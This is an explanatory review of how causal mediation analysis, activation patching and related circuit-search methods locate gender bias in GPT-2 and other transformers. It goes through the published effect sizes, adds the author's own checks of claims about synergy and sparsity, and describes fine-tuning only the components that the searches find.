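# Locating gender bias in transformer components with causal mediation analysis, and repairing it there

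## How gender bias is measured and traced through a transformer

Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to connect people, jobs or traits with one gender where the text gives no reason to. For example, a model shows this bias if it reads "The nurse said that" and gives "she" a much higher probability than "he", since the text doesn't indicate the nurse's gender. Models learn such associations from their training text. In the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023) found no agreement on how to measure the bias and criticised existing work for flawed metrics and small datasets.

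Researchers use causal mediation analysis to trace which internal parts of a model carry the influence of the word "nurse" to the pronoun the model predicts, a narrower purpose than scoring how biased the model is. They hope to then edit those parts and leave the rest alone. Statisticians developed the method for questions such as how a drug works. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), with GPT-2 as their main test case.

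### From words to a prediction

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a network of stacked layers. Each word enters as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and this vector travels up through the layers at the word's own position. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model components, write one layer's work as an addition (leaving out some rescaling steps):

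x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

Every part of the layer reads the vector and adds something to it, so the vector at the top is a sum of contributions. A researcher can change one contribution and see how the prediction changes. A last step turns the top vector at the final position into one score per word, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier word a weight, which determines how much it reads from that word, and copies a transformed version of what it reads to the current position. In "The nurse said that", a head working at "that" may put most of its weight on "nurse" and copy any gender information in the vector there. Each layer contains many heads that work in parallel. The small version of GPT-2 has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

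The MLP layer, which the survey calls a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Researchers often describe the layer as a memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern, such as the word "nurse", and the second outputs what the model learned to associate with that pattern during training.

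"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for a hidden unit of an MLP, one of the numbers between the MLP's two matrices. Vig and colleagues use it for one coordinate of a layer's output vector. Switching off a hidden unit removes the contribution of one learned pattern. Setting an output coordinate to a fixed value changes a number to which many heads and MLP layers have already added. A claim that a handful of neurons carry gender bias therefore means something different under each definition.

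### The bias ratio

Vig and colleagues measure bias on a prompt u by comparing two continuations:

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun | u) / p(stereotypical pronoun | u)

For the prompt "The nurse said that", the bias measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For "The doctor said that", it is the probability of "she" divided by the probability of "he". A value below 1 means that the model makes the stereotypical pronoun more likely, a value above 1 means that it makes the other pronoun more likely, and a value of 1 means that both are equally likely.

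The ratio compares only the probabilities of "he" and "she". In the published nurse example, "he" gets 3.1% and "she" gets 22.4%, so the ratio ignores about three quarters of the probability. A model so damaged that it gives both pronouns the same tiny probability would still score a perfect 1. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a closely related measure has the same problem, because damage that pushes the output towards uniform can look like progress. A ratio near 1 is therefore a sign of successful repair only if the model can still do everything else.

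A repaired model should still use gender correctly where it is part of a word's meaning. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, call this factual gender (woman and she, man and he) and separate it from stereotypical gender, which comes from social expectation and can differ between times and cultures (nurse and she, pilot and he). Continuing "The woman said that" with "she" is correct English, so a good repair would bring the ratio for "nurse" close to 1 and leave the ratio for "woman" unchanged. The distinction is not always sharp. Veloso and Schütze count personal names as factual gender, for instance, but admit that a guess from a name can be wrong.

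Most datasets also treat gender as binary. Vig and colleagues regret this in their own data and try a partial remedy, replacing the profession with "person" and the pronoun with "they". It works poorly, because the probability the model gives "they" may reflect its plural use. There is also no agreement on how an unbiased model should divide probability among the pronouns. The conference version of Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues' study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, points out that such a model might give "he", "she" and "they" equal shares, or might give "they" as much as the other two together. The ratio of "he" to "she" avoids this choice by leaving out "they".

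### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, provides the definitions that carry over to language models. Its example is a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also act on the disease, or strengthen or weaken the drug. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect may pass.

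The total effect is the difference in outcome between patients on the drug and patients off it, when their aspirin use can change in response to the drug. The natural direct effect is the change in outcome when each patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they took without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken on it, so this change must come from the aspirin.

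The word "natural" distinguishes the natural direct effect from the controlled direct effect, a simpler quantity for which the experimenter fixes the same aspirin dose for everybody. The two can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the patient's usual level, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter fixes aspirin at a positive dose at which the drug works. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) reports that Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and that Pearl adopted and renamed it.

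In a language model a change of word takes the place of the drug, the bias ratio takes the place of recovery, and some internal component takes the place of the aspirin. Vig and colleagues replace the profession with a word of the opposite factual gender, so that "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". Write y(man, z_nurse) for the ratio when the input word is "man" but the mediator z keeps the value it had under "nurse". Then, with E for the average over all test sentences:

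- Total effect: TE = E[ y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1 ]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[ y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1 ]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[ y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1 ]

Pearl measures an effect as the difference between two outcomes. Vig and colleagues divide that difference by the starting value, because y varies widely from sentence to sentence.

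### The nurse example in numbers

After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y, the ratio of "he" to "she", is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. The total effect is the second ratio divided by the first, minus 1, or about 93, which means that changing "nurse" to "man" makes the ratio about 94 times as large. (The paper reports 92.6 because it rounds the two ratios before dividing; without that rounding, the result is 93.8.)

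The mediator can be a single neuron. *The numbers in this paragraph and the two after it are invented, apart from the four published percentages.* We run "The man said that" and store the neuron's value at the word "man". We then run "The nurse said that" again, replacing this one neuron's value at "nurse" with the stored value. If "he" rises to 6% and "she" falls to 20%, the ratio of "he" to "she" is now 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.30 / 0.138 − 1, or about 1.2. This looks negligible, at a little over 1% of the total effect of 93.8.

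The invented neuron's effect looks quite different on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of y equals the logit of one pronoun minus the logit of the other. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this logit difference most as a measure, because contributions to the residual stream roughly add up on it. Changing "nurse" to "man" moves the logarithm from −1.98 to 2.57, a distance of 4.55. The invented neuron moves it from −1.98 to −1.20, which is 17% of the way. Whether a component seems to matter therefore depends partly on the choice of metric. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with several other metrics and report that their findings held.

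Measuring the same neuron's direct effect requires running "The man said that" with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. If this gives a ratio of 12.0, the direct effect is about 85.7. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 86.9, which is less than the total effect. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here from "man" back to "nurse". The simpler rule that the total equals direct plus indirect holds for linear systems, but a transformer is not linear. In this example, giving the neuron its "man" value in the nurse sentence adds 1.2 to the effect, while removing that value from the man sentence subtracts 8.1.

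A large indirect effect shows that gender information passes through a component, but not necessarily that a stereotype does, which matters for any work that builds on this design. "Man" has factual gender, while "nurse" has stereotypical gender. If a neuron carried only the factual maleness of "man", copying its activation into the nurse sentence would still make "he" more likely. The neuron would therefore have a large indirect effect even though it had nothing to do with stereotypes about nurses.

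### Why a model allows what a patient does not

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. To find out how much aspirin a patient would take on the drug, a doctor has to give the drug, and the patient can then no longer serve as an untreated case. Robins and Greenland had already noted that one would need to test the same group twice. Two randomised groups do not solve this, because nobody knows which untreated patients would have taken aspirin if given the drug. Much of Pearl's paper therefore deals with the extra assumptions under which ordinary data suffice. Roughly, once the researcher has adjusted for background factors, knowing how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug must not help predict how that patient would respond to any given combination of drug and aspirin.

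This assumption is unnecessary for a model, because its weights stay fixed and nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the same sentence gives the same probabilities each time. A researcher can run a sentence with "nurse", run it again with "man" in its place, store every internal value from both runs, and then do a third run that combines values from the two. Vig and colleagues call this the major advantage of applying the method to networks instead of patients.

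The average covers only the sentences written for the test, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results don't show how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt. The mixed run may also put the network in a state that no real sentence would produce, because it inserts one "man" value into an otherwise "nurse" computation.

### Why reading gender from a vector is not enough

Before causal methods spread, researchers usually used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors while the model stays frozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019. Probing produced a large catalogue of what model activity contains, but they urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

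If a probe recovers "female" from the vector at "nurse", that vector contains gender information. But later layers may not use this information to predict a pronoun, and Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the probe learned from what the model learned.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes and interventions gave different results in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the positions that showed the objects, but replacing the activity there no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. The two kinds of evidence are therefore not interchangeable, but we can't infer from object counting how often they differ for gender.

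Encoded gender information, which someone can read from a model's internal activity, is different from expressed bias, which appears in the output. Training may reduce the expressed bias but leave the encoded information in place, for example by weakening a component's influence on the output without changing what that component computes.

### Patching, ablation and gradients

Activation patching tests whether the difference between two inputs affects the output through a given component. As in the nurse example, a researcher stores the component's activity in one run, inserts it into another, and compares the outputs. The natural indirect effect is a formula for measuring the result of this experiment. Patching controls for whatever the two inputs share. "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" have the same grammar, length and verb, so a patch between them tracks only the differences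 between "nurse" and "man". Those differences include more than gender, since only "nurse" names an occupation, so a careful experimenter tries several pairs.

In ablation, the experimenter sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what the model loses. The result is less specific than with patching. Switching off a head that reads from "nurse" may remove the gender association, but also the information that the word names a person or is singular. Zero also has no special meaning inside a network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that zeros and averages both push a model too far from any activity it could really have, and that activity from another real input is the better replacement. Still, ablation is the closest to an actual repair, because a developer can leave the component switched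 off permanently.

Both methods are slow when there are many candidates, since each component needs its own run. Gradient-based attribution answers a cheaper question: which parts are worth testing at all? The gradient gives the rate at which the output would change with a small change in each component's activity. Multiply it by the difference in activity between the two runs and the result is an estimate of what patching would do:

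change in output ≈ gradient × (activity under "man" − activity under "nurse")

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. The estimate approximates a curved function with a straight line, so it can be badly wrong for large changes. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Zhang and colleagues rate gradient scores as moderate causal evidence and patching as strong. They advise using gradient scores, which take less compute, to draw up a shortlist and then confirming it with interventions.

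The same estimate works for edges, the connections between components. Researchers multiply the change in the sending component's output by the sensitivity of the model's output to the receiving component's input. They then assemble the highest-scoring edges into a circuit, a subset of components and edges that reproduces most of a behaviour with everything else switched off. The share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces is called its faithfulness.

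### Sufficient but not necessary

Two attention heads, A and B, might each copy the gender of the subject to the last position. A later component, C, reads their outputs and raises the probability of "he" when they carry a male signal. Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit of this shape to show that patching activations from one run into another can give a different result from patching in the opposite direction. The results depend on whether C needs one signal or both.

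| Experiment | C needs only one signal (OR) | C needs both signals (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" run, with head A taken from the "man" run | Output shifts to "he" | No change |
| "Man" run, with head A taken from the "nurse" run | No change | Output loses its shift to "he" |

In the OR column, head A is sufficient because its signal alone produces the whole shift, but it is not necessary because head B produces the shift when A's signal is missing. In the AND column, head A is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments would call the same head decisive or irrelevant, depending on which one they ran.

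The top row is the indirect effect of head A, and the bottom row is its direct effect. With the total effect set to 1, both effects equal 1 in the OR structure, so they sum to twice the total, while both are 0 in the AND structure. This is a minimal example of Pearl's warning that direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect in non-linear systems, and it is a reason not to read an indirect effect as a component's "share" of the bias.

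Real transformers contain OR structures. Researchers have found backup heads, which normally contribute little but take over when the head that usually performs the task is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablation showed only about 30% of the original head's contribution. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also notes that restoring a behaviour by patching can identify components that the intact model doesn't need. Many cases will lie between the two columns. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER type, in which each branch contributes part of the effect, and shows that a circuit with only one branch of an OR gate is incomplete.

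That incompleteness can make a repair fail. Suppose heads A and B can each carry the stereotype about nurses on their own, and a search finds only A. The finding is correct, since A can cause the biased pronoun, but if the developer switches A off, the model still predicts "she" because of B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for several kinds of evidence before a circuit is trusted: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to prompts not used in the search.

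## The first causal mediation study of gender bias, on GPT-2

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They describe the effects of gender bias as sparse, because a small part of the network accounts for most of them, synergistic, because some components amplify one another, and decomposable, because the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Of these properties, sparsity matters most for repair, because it leaves a developer with fewer components to edit.

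The study also set a pattern for later work. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, describes causal interpretability in terms of mediation analysis and discusses whether researchers should choose a neuron, the full output of an MLP layer, or a larger part of the network as the mediator. Vig and colleagues chose neurons and attention heads, and needed a different kind of sentence for each.

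### Why one test changes the profession and the other the pronoun

The neuron test fills 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. As in the nurse example, the experimenters replace the profession with "man" or "woman" and copy neuron values at that word. A neuron here is a coordinate of a layer's output or of the word embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input.

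Sentences like "The nurse said that" are of little use for studying attention because they mention only one person for a head to read from. For the attention test, Vig and colleagues therefore used Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test how a system decides whom a pronoun refers to. In the Winobias prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The bias measure is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring".

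The experimenters then change "she" to "he". Both occupations stay in place, so a head's attention weights from the pronoun cover the same words in both runs, and the weights from the "he" run can be substituted into the "she" run. The mediator in this test is the head's attention weights, not the information it copies from the words it attends to.

The two tests also differ in what an unbiased model would score. In the Winobias sentence, either pronoun could refer to either person, so a model without stereotypes would have a total effect of zero. In the profession test, its total effect would be well above zero, because "he" is the expected pronoun after "man". When Vig and colleagues checked their templates, "he" was on average 21.9 times as likely as "she" after "man", and "she" was 17.2 times as likely as "he" after "woman". A model that gave both pronouns equal probability after every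 profession would therefore have a total effect of roughly 16 to 21.

Peer reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference where the study appeared, found the sentences too simple. In the published reviews, one reviewer notes that verbs such as "cry" and "drive" may have gender associations of their own, and doubts that the results would hold for more complex sentences. The design removes part of the first problem, because the same verb appears in the "nurse" and "man" versions, but it does not address the second.

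### How strongly each version reacts

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Winobias, filtered | Winobias, all 160 sentences | Winogender, filtered | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, untrained | 117M | 12 × 12 | 0.07 | – | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| distil | 82M | 6 × 12 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| small | 117M | 12 × 12 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| medium | 345M | 24 × 16 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
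| large | 774M | 36 × 20 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| xl | 1,558M | 48 × 25 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

The table gives the total effects that Vig and colleagues measured. "Filtered" means they dropped every sentence with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences, which implies that the effect went against the stereotype in 44 sentences. Filtering doubles the effect for GPT-2 small and multiplies it by about ten for the distilled version, which shows almost no effect on the full set.

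Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, possibly because they imitate their training text more accurately. On Winobias the trend holds without the filter, but its strength depends on the measure. From distilled GPT-2 to GPT-2 xl, the filtered ratio effect grows about ninefold, while total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the two normalised probabilities) grows only from 0.36 to 0.46. On the profession test, the effect does not grow steadily with model size.

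The untrained network barely reacts to any of the three datasets, and Vig and colleagues infer that training causes the bias. They are surely right, but the untrained network's effect of 0.12 on the profession test is weak evidence. An untrained network has not learned that "man" goes with "he" either, so the increase from 0.12 to 112.3 with training mixes factual gender with stereotypes. The correlation between the logarithm of the effect and crowdsourced ratings of how gendered each profession is provides better evidence. It ranges from 0.35 to 0.45 across the versions of GPT-2.

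Vig and colleagues also report that the average effect in GPT-2 small is much larger for female-stereotyped professions (129) than for male-stereotyped ones (15). They suggest that the stereotypes about the female professions are stronger.

The published averages cast doubt on these labels. The calculation in this paragraph is the author's own. The overall average is 112.3 and the two groups average 129.4 and 15.2, so the first group must carry about 85% of the weight. For the other four versions, it must carry 81% to 82%. Yet the study lists only 29 professions as female-stereotyped and 130 as male-stereotyped, so the larger weight fits the male group. The labels may be the wrong way round, or "female" may refer to the word "woman" that replaced the profession. Either way, one group dominates the average, and the other group's effect of 15 is close to what a model without stereotypes would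 show.

### Ten heads out of 144

Vig and colleagues used two selection methods to find out how many heads mediate the effect. Top-k measures each head separately and takes the k heads with the largest indirect effects. Greedy selection starts with the strongest head, then repeatedly tests each remaining head together with those already chosen and adds the one that increases the joint effect most. Greedy selection accounts for overlap between heads but takes far more computation, because it repeats nearly the whole round of tests for each head it adds.

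In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten greedily chosen heads matches the effect of intervening on all 144. The first six chosen are in layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0), near the middle of the network, and the other four are in layers 7, 1 and 0. Across the four versions from distil to large, matching the full effect takes 6% to 8% of heads on Winobias and 4% to 5% on Winogender. The untrained network has no such cluster of heads with strong effects.

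Ten heads can match the effect of all 144 without containing all of the bias. Vig and colleagues report that many of the remaining heads reduce the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net effect. For example, if twenty heads each add 1 to the effect and twenty each subtract 0.5, the net effect is 10. Ten of the positive heads match that, but switching them off leaves ten more that each add 1.

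The three strongest heads read from different places. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer:

- Head 5-10 puts its weight on the occupation that fits the stereotype of the pronoun, such as "nurse" when the pronoun is "she".
- Head 5-8 puts its weight on the words just after that occupation.
- Head 4-6 puts its weight on the other occupation, the one that goes against the stereotype.

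Jesse Vig had linked head 5-10 to pronoun resolution in 2019 by examining its attention patterns. Other researchers had found a head with a similar role in layer 5 of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Head 5-10 probably also helps GPT-2 work out whom "she" refers to in sentences without stereotypes, so deleting it to reduce bias could damage that ability. The experiment did not test what the model loses without the head.

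### A few hundred neurons, and the embedding layer

Greedy selection required too much computation for neurons, so Vig and colleagues ranked them individually and added them in blocks of 96. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons matches the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons are in layers 0 and 1, the word embedding and the first layer above it. Neuron effects are strongest at the bottom of the network, with only a small rise in the middle layers, where the effects of attention heads were strongest.

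The design of the test guarantees that the embedding layer matters, because the network receives the identity of the word only there. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" makes every later computation the same as for "The man said that", so the ratio changes by the total effect. This would hold for any model and any pair of words. We therefore learn little from this result about where the network adds a stereotype to "nurse".

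It also makes the 4% less surprising. GPT-2 small has 768 neurons in the embedding and 768 in the output of each of its twelve layers, or 9,984 in total. The embedding alone is 7.7% of these and is sufficient by construction. So 4%, roughly 400 neurons, is about half the size of a set that any experimenter could have named in advance, which is a much smaller reduction than a comparison with all 9,984 suggests.

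Neurons in successive layers are also linked. Vig and colleagues plotted each neuron's indirect effect layer by layer and saw vertical stripes, because a coordinate with a strong effect in one layer kept it in the next. They suspected that the residual stream carries the value upwards. If so, the neuron count includes the same signal several times.

In the gender-neutral version of the test, which uses "person" and "they", the neurons with the largest effects are no longer strongly concentrated in the bottom layers. Vig and colleagues report that only about 30 of the top 100 neurons in GPT-2 small lie in the embedding and the first layer, with the rest spread over the layers up to the ninth. The total effects are also much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four versions of the model up to large. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

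### Do the neurons amplify one another?

In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing each neuron separately add up to 4.0. Changing all of them at once gives 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically, and they find a gap of this kind in every version:

| | distil | small | medium | large | xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single-neuron effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
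| Effect of all neurons together | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

*The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of heads are the author's own check, not a published result.* A ratio measure can produce a gap like this even when the neurons do not interact. Suppose ten neurons each multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.5, whatever the other nine do. Each has an effect of 0.5 on its own, so the single effects sum to 5. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 57.7, for an effect of about 57. On a logarithmic scale, the ten single effects would add up to the joint effect, and there would be no apparent synergy.

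This could explain the whole gap in GPT-2 small, but only if the effects vary enough between sentences. If independent effects in a sentence sum to s, their joint effect can be at most e^s − 1, because 1 + x is never larger than e^x. If s equaled its published average of 4.0 in every sentence, the limit would be about 54, roughly half of the observed average of 112.3. If s were 2.5 in half of the sentences and 5.5 in the other half, its average would still be 4.0, but the joint effect could average up to 127.

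For the distilled version, the limit is about 900, far above the observed 130.9, so synergy isn't needed to explain the result. GPT-2 large is harder to explain without synergy because its single effects sum to 2.1, which gives a limit of about 7. The observed value is 96.9, and only a very uneven spread across sentences could account for the difference. Real interaction between neurons looks more plausible in the larger versions, though averages alone cannot confirm it or rule it out.

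Vig and colleagues found that the sum of the heads' single effects differs from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, and concluded that heads work mostly independently. The multiplication rule also predicts a small gap. If ten heads each multiply the ratio by 1.02, their single effects sum to 0.20 and their joint effect is 0.22, a gap of about 9%. The contrast between independent heads and synergistic neurons may therefore come largely from the size of the effects, because multiplied effects nearly add up only when they are small.

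Vig and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating many of their analyses with three other measures: the difference between the normalised probabilities, total variation distance, and a measure based on the logarithm of a probability ratio. The same layers and heads stand out, although the effects look less sparse in absolute terms. These repetitions support the claims about where the effects lie, but they do not test the claim about synergy because they omit the comparison of single and joint neuron effects.

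### Do direct and indirect effects add up?

Although a transformer is not linear, the direct and indirect effects of attention heads in GPT-2 nearly sum to the total effect, both for single heads and for all heads together. Vig and colleagues call this surprising and work out the condition behind it. With z for the attention weights, the sum is exact if

y(he, z_he) − y(he, z_she) = y(she, z_he) − y(she, z_she)

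In words, switching the attention weights from their "she" values to their "he" values must change the ratio by the same amount whichever pronoun is in the sentence. Dividing both sides by the starting ratio and averaging over sentences gives total effect = direct effect + indirect effect. When the researchers plotted the two sides of this equation against each other for every head and every Winobias sentence, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78, so the rule holds well on average but with considerable scatter.

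Small effects also explain most of why the direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total effect. If the mediator multiplies the ratio by 1 + a and everything else multiplies it by 1 + b, the total effect is a + b + ab, while the direct and indirect effects sum to a + b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.19, the missing term ab is about 0.01, too small to notice. With effects as large as those in the profession test, it would be very large. The profession test can't be used to check this because the sum holds trivially there. Once an experimenter replaces all neurons at the word's position, no direct path remains.

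In every version of GPT-2 except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect of the attention heads is larger than the direct effect, so most of the pronoun's influence comes from changing where the heads attend. Vig and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the pronoun's own embedding, since "he" may make "was caring" less likely than "she" does, regardless of the occupation mentioned earlier.

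### Weaker agreement outside GPT-2

Vig and colleagues also tested two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. As in GPT-2, a few heads had most of the indirect effect, and the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect.

Masked models, which fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, gave mixed results. There is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words with BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa, so the researchers tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effect is concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranges from 0.30 to 0.95. The researchers suspect that the scoring causes the disagreement. If so, we cannot tell from these results whether gender bias is spread more widely within masked models than within GPT-2.

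The neuron results vary even among left-to-right models. None of the five additional models shows GPT-2's exact pattern of a peak at the embedding followed by a sharp drop, and in Transformer-XL the effect rises through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling theory for this. They report that larger versions of the same model generally have larger total effects, but their profession results show the opposite for masked models. The total effect falls from 29.6 in RoBERTa's base version to 1.8 in its large one, and from 3.7 to 1.8 in BERT.

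### Tracing several components at once

Ranking components one by one misses combinations, and greedy selection takes too long in large models. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared mediation analysis with two other search methods on GPT-2 small. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) focused on the search for a set of components in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*.

They first measured how far pairs of components depart from additivity by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, they found both positive and negative departures for heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 and for pairs of whole MLP layers. Positive departures can arise without any interaction, because the effects use the same kind of ratio as the 2020 study, and two independent components with effects a and b produce a departure of ab through multiplication alone. A negative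 departure between two components that each raise the ratio would be more informative, since it would suggest that they have partly overlapping effects.

Their search method gives each component a dial m between 0 and 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activity, at 1 it takes the activity from the changed sentence, and in between it gets a mixture of the two. Gradient descent then adjusts all the dials together to minimise

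1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ m(1 − m)

The first term shrinks as the joint effect grows. The second penalises using many components, and the third penalises dials that stay halfway. All dials start at 0.5. The two penalties increase during the search, which stops when few enough dials remain above 0.5. On GPT-2 medium with Winogender, this search was 229 times as fast as greedy selection and 1.76 times as fast as top-k.

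On GPT-2 small, the heads it picks overlap more with the greedy choice than with the top-k choice (a similarity of 0.64 against 0.44, where 1 means identical sets). Yan and colleagues used all 160 Winobias sentences without a filter. These are the joint effects they found for 10% and 40% of the heads:

| Model | Heads in total | Top-k, 10% | Top-k, 40% | Gradient search, 10% | Gradient search, 40% |
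|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1,200 | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 0.089 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.279 | 0.415 | 0.752 | 2.747 |

In both GPT-2 versions and in Qwen3-1.7B, going from 10% to 40% of the heads increases the effect by less than a tenth, which supports the early finding that a small share of heads produces most of it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect more than triples over the same range, and top-k finds only a fraction of what the gradient search finds. On Winogender, however, top-k does better than the gradient search in Llama at 10% of the heads, with 0.450 against 0.366. Top-k then gets worse as it adds heads, falling to 0.366 at 40%. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B are of similar size, so the number of parameters does not explain why they differ so much.

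Yan and colleagues also report a "half-half" rule. In every model they tested, about half of the heads or neurons raise the effect and the other half lower it, so a carefully chosen subset can have a larger effect than the whole. This fits the earlier observation that many heads in GPT-2 counteract the overall effect.

Yan and colleagues find that changing a subset of neurons can have a much larger effect than replacing the profession outright, which had an effect of 112.3 in the 2020 study. They define a neuron as one coordinate of an MLP layer's output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream, so their neuron counts are not directly comparable with those from 2020. In GPT-2 small, the best single neuron raises the ratio by only 3.7%, but the joint effect is 146 for up to 5% of the neurons, 1,320 for up to 10%, and 8,655 for up to 15%. In Qwen3-1.7B, the joint effect reaches about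 200 billion.

Yan and colleagues describe this growth as exponential and highly non-linear. For GPT-2 small, it is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio changes is about 5.0 at 5% of the neurons, 7.2 at 10% and 9.1 at 15%, compared with about 4.7 when the word is replaced. On this scale, the largest subset moves the model about twice as far as a real change of word, rather than 77 times as far.

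Even a shift twice as large is more than the stereotype can account for. The search picks the neurons that push the pronoun hardest and leaves out those that push it the other way. The resulting set shows how far someone could steer the pronoun, but a developer who wants to remove the bias needs to know which components make the unmodified model favour "she" after "nurse".

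## Three search methods compared on GPT-2 small, and fine-tuning of what they find

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used three methods to search GPT-2 small for the components behind its pronoun stereotypes, then retrained only the components each method had found. They used the profession sentences from the 2020 study, but with 299 professions instead of 169, for a total of 5,083 sentences. They asked which of the model's 144 attention heads bring gender information to the last position, where the model predicts the pronoun.

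All three methods compare each sentence with a counterfactual that replaces the profession with "man" or "woman", as in the 2020 neuron test. They therefore share that test's weakness of not separating factual gender from stereotypes.

### How each method chooses components

For mediation analysis, Chintam and colleagues used the top-k selection from the 2020 study. They patched the output of each head separately and kept the ten heads with the largest indirect effects, because the effects drop off quickly after that.

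ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, tests edges, the connections between components, instead of heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out the procedure:

1. Start from the complete network, with every edge in place.
2. Begin at the output and take the edges that lead into it one by one.
3. On each edge, substitute the signal from the counterfactual sentence and measure how much the result changes.
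4. Remove the edge for good if the change is below a threshold. Otherwise keep it.
5. Move back to the earlier components and repeat until the input.

Chintam and colleagues measured how much the difference in probability between the two pronouns changed, and set the threshold at 0.01. The search left a circuit of heads, MLP layers and embeddings. They fine-tuned the whole circuit in one experiment and only its heads in another.

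DiffMask+ is their own method, which they adapted from an earlier one called DiffMask. Like Yan and colleagues' later search, it gives every head a dial between 0 (its own output) and 1 (the counterfactual output). Training adjusts all 144 dials together to minimise

p(stereotypical pronoun) / p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) + λ (expected number of heads in use − 10) + KL divergence

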